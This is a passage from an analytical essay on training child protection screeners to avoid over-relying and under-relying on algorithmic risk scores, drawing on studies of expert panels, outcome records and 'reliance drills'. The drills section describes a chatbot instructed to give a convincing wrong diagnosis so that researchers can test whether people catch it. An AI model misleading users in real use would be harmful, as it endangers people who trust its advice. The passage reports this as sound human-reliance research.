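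| Under-reliance (a safe child investigated) | 10 | 21 |
| Over-reliance (a child in danger missed) | 10 | 21 |

The novices match the experienced workers' override rate exactly, but they do no better than if they had picked 30 children at random. They make twice as many errors of each kind. It would be more convincing if the novices overrode the same cases as the experienced workers, for the same reasons.

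Even then, experienced workers aren't a proven standard. A novice who imitated Allegheny's staff might pick up their skill, but also the false beliefs about the model and the responses to office pressure that Kawakami and colleagues found there.

### Feedback on each step

Trainers can give feedback without an outcome by assessing the steps that lead to a decision. *PACE* (2026), for example, describes a system that recommends what trainee 911 call-takers should practise next. One of the call-takers and training officers surveyed said it was more useful to know exactly which part of the protocol a trainee had missed than to know that the trainee had struggled with medical calls.

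A child protection trainer could likewise check whether a trainee asked about injuries, read the family's history and considered information the score doesn't include. To catch both over-reliance and under-reliance, the trainer would have to check these steps when the trainee accepts the score as well as when they override it. Managers who ask for reasons only when someone overrides a score make it easier to accept the score than to override it.

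The system's recommendations agreed with expert judgement in 881 of 923 cases (95%). Like the critical use experiment, this agreement rate measures resemblance to experts, not whether callers got better help. A trainee can also complete every step and still decide poorly.

Asking trainees to write down their reasons may also worsen their judgement. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which putting complex judgements into words led people to rely on criteria that were easier to explain but less reliable. A trainer who marks written reasons may end up rewarding people for explaining themselves well, even if their judgement is poor.

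### Prompts about what the tool cannot see

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when they know what information it lacks. In their experiment, 664 people in the United States predicted the prices of 24 houses with help from a model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish.

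Participants learned the actual price after each of the first 12 predictions, but got no feedback on the last 12. One group got no prompt about the missing facts. Another saw a prompt listing them once, at the start. A third saw the same prompt at the start and again with every house, where the missing facts were also highlighted.

| | How much closer than the model people came to the sale price, on average |
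|---|---|
| No prompts | $17,466 |
| One prompt at the start | $15,560 |
| A prompt with every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy overall. The single prompt made predictions worse among people with less experience browsing houses for sale, but the evidence for this is weak because the estimated effect is slightly less than twice its standard error. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the prompt lowered these people's trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. People who saw a prompt with every house showed no such loss, perhaps because the repeated list helped them limit their doubts to what the model had missed.

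The repeated prompts also seem to have changed how experienced house-hunters used the model. Many of those in the other two groups appear to have relied more on their own reading of the facts. One person who saw the single prompt wrote that the predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because the model lacked information. With repeated prompts, the model's estimate and the three missing facts together explained experienced people's predictions much better. They may have been less inclined to reject useful advice, but the experiment did not measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

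The results for heating are the most relevant to training without an answer key. Knowing the type of heating would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the other facts already provided most of the same information. During practice, the prompts still seem to have led less experienced people to give heating weight. The effect had disappeared by the test, presumably because they had learned from the sale prices that heating didn't help.

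Hotline screeners rarely get such a correction. Holstein and colleagues suggest that prompts may be more helpful in jobs without immediate feedback, where people have less chance to discover what a tool is missing. But prompts could also do more harm there, because nothing would stop people from giving too much weight to a fact the tool lacks.

The researchers call one version of this mistake "double counting". The radiologists in the third section made a similar mistake when they did not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. If a tool uses benefit records, for example, its score may already reflect a job loss that the caller mentions. Counting the job loss again can lead the screener to under-rely on a low score or over-rely on a high one. A prompt that lists the information the tool lacks does not show the screener how much of that information the score already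 reflects indirectly.

### Training designed with social workers

Trainers can also ask the people who do the job what good decisions look like. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami and colleagues borrow a method from education called backward design. Trainers first decide what trainees should be able to do, then how to tell whether they can do it, and then what exercises to use. For the Allegheny tool, the researchers drew their first learning objectives from earlier research with the county's workers and planned to refine them with workers, community members and agency leaders. One objective was to recognise when the model is more or less reliable.

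Researchers have outlined two training exercises. In one, workers practise on historical cases and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score and then learn how close they were.

Score-guessing has a trustworthy answer key because the right answer is whatever score the tool calculates. The exercise could correct some Allegheny workers' belief that adding people to a report always raises the score. This might reduce under-reliance by stopping workers from dismissing a high score just because the family is large. It might also reduce over-reliance by showing workers which worrying facts don't change the score. But even a worker who guesses every score correctly might not know when to follow the tool.

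The exercise with historical cases is closer to the real job, but if its feedback is based on foster placements, trainees will learn to predict placements. Kawakami and colleagues therefore want workers to help choose the measures as well as the exercises. They did not plan to develop the training fully or introduce it in the county, so the project does not show whether such training works.

Workers' goals may also differ from those of managers and families. Allegheny County DHS lists three aims for the tool: miss fewer signs of possible maltreatment, carry out fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and make screeners' use of data more consistent. The first two would give trainers a reason to measure missed dangers and unnecessary investigations separately. Consistency is a less useful training goal because a team can become more consistent by making the same mistake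 every time.

### Panels of reviewers

Trainers can grade trainees only on cases where the evidence is strong and use the rest for discussion. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how to teach programming students to work with AI, recommends practice with a mix of AI outputs that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, plausible but unsuited to the context, or correct for the wrong reason. In child protection, a high risk score would be correct for the wrong reason if it was high because of a jailed father's record when the child was actually in danger from someone else.

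The review also recommends independent ways to settle which output is right, such as software tests. Child protection has no test as decisive, but expert agreement of the kind De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2021) used to train a model (see the fourth section) could help. A trainer could grade trainees only on old cases where several experts agree without seeing the score or the outcome.

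The value of agreement among experts depends on whether they make independent mistakes. Suppose five reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question. If their mistakes are independent, they will all agree in about a third of cases, and only about 1 in 1,000 of those unanimous answers will be wrong. Now suppose that in one case in ten, something in the file misleads all five. About a quarter of their unanimous answers will then be wrong, and new screeners trained on those answers would learn the same mistakes.

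*Using text mining and machine learning for detection of child abuse* (2016) shows how much a second reading can change an answer key. Researchers trained a model on the judgements of about 500 professionals at JGZ, a Dutch youth health service. JGZ's liaison officer for child abuse then reviewed 29 files where the model disagreed with the recorded judgement.

In 20 of the files, the model had predicted abuse but the record showed none. The officer agreed with the record in only two of them. In the other nine, the record showed presumed abuse that the model had not predicted, and the officer thought the record was wrong in four. Someone who followed the model in those four cases would count as over-relying on it if judged against the record, but not if judged against the officer's view.

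The researchers warn that one person's review cannot validate a model, and they arranged this one mainly to help staff accept the system. The officer was also asked whether she agreed with the model, so its predictions may have influenced her. She reviewed only cases where the model and the record disagreed, so she could not find mistakes they shared.

A panel would need to choose different files to measure each error. It needs cases where the score was misleading to test for over-reliance, and cases where the score was right but screeners tend to reject it to test for under-reliance. A panel that reviews only complaints or tragedies will mostly find cases where the score was misleading. Cases on which the experts agree unanimously also tend to be easier, so good marks on them don't show how a trainee would handle a case that divides the experts.

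Many workplaces will have to settle for one expert's opinion. *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System* describes emergency departments where medical directors gave staff feedback on cases after the departments introduced a tool that helps detect child abuse. Feedback from one director is much easier to arrange than a panel, but staff may learn the director's habits along with good judgement.

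### Later outcomes

Hospital records and later reports can settle some of the cases on which a panel disagrees. Grimon and Mills used hospital records to evaluate Colorado's tool, and a trainer could use similar records to choose practice cases. If the cases are old, trainees can learn the outcome in seconds instead of waiting months or years.

Trainees can still learn the wrong lesson from individual outcomes. If one in ten children in a certain kind of case is later harmed, a trainee who practises on five such cases has a 59% chance of seeing no harm, and may then conclude that these cases are safe. Telling trainees how often harm followed in a large group of similar cases would be more informative.

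Later outcomes also reveal missed dangers better than they reveal unnecessary investigations, as the fifth section explained. Hospital records rarely show the harm these investigations do. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, that burden falls mostly on the family and is largely invisible.

Trainees who get feedback only from hospital records would therefore learn to investigate more. They would over-rely less on low scores and under-rely less on high ones, but over-reliance on high scores and under-reliance on low ones could become more common without anyone noticing. A fairer answer key would include evidence of the harm that investigations cause, such as families' own accounts.

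### Reliance drills

Trainers can also create cases in which they know the advice is wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes secretly adding mistakes to AI advice to see whether people notice them. Companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam emails. In the paper's example, a patient has a heart sound that points to a hole between the heart's upper chambers. A chatbot typically answers this question correctly, but when instructed to mislead the user, it attributes the sound to a narrowed heart valve and gives a convincing explanation.

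The proposed procedure has five steps:

1. Choose mistakes that matter but aren't too obvious.
2. Assess the risk, and use a separate training environment if a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone stopped it.
3. Run the drill.
4. Check for harm, including stress among staff, and explain the exercise to them.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and moving on to a course if the person keeps missing mistakes.

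As a drill, the paper suggests altering perhaps one in every 1,000 emails that an AI drafts for doctors to send to patients. A doctor who sends 50 such emails a day would face a drill about once every four working weeks, so estimating that doctor's over-reliance rate would take a long time. More frequent drills would give better estimates but might make doctors suspicious of good drafts.

Someone who rejected all advice would pass every drill. The paper says that people may become under-reliant afterwards, and recommends telling them that AI can also catch illnesses they might miss. It also says that researchers could in theory test for both errors. The obvious way is to include difficult questions that the AI gets right and most people get wrong without it, and count how often people reject the advice. A company that tests its staff with fake scam emails could similarly check how many genuine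 emails they report as scams.

No trial has yet shown whether the proposed drills work, but the paper outlines one. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and a drill on one or two unscored questions. The researchers would compare over-reliance and overall performance between the two AI groups. A lower overall score in the drill group could indicate under-reliance, but the score could stay the same if a fall in over-reliance offset a rise in under-reliance. Since the questions have known answers, the researchers could detect such a rise by also counting how often each group rejected correct advice.

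Drills are harder to adapt to child protection, but a trainer could recreate Allegheny's software fault by deleting some of a family's records and showing the resulting score. The trainer would know the score didn't reflect the family's full records, even without knowing whether the child was in danger. A screener who accepted the score without noticing the mismatch would have failed to check it. These drills should be run only in a training environment, because a false low score could leave a real child at risk.

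The same method doesn't work for under-reliance, because trainers can make a score wrong by altering it but can't assume that an unaltered score is right about the child. An under-reliance drill would need old cases in which a panel and later outcomes both supported the score, preferably cases that screeners often misjudge without the score.
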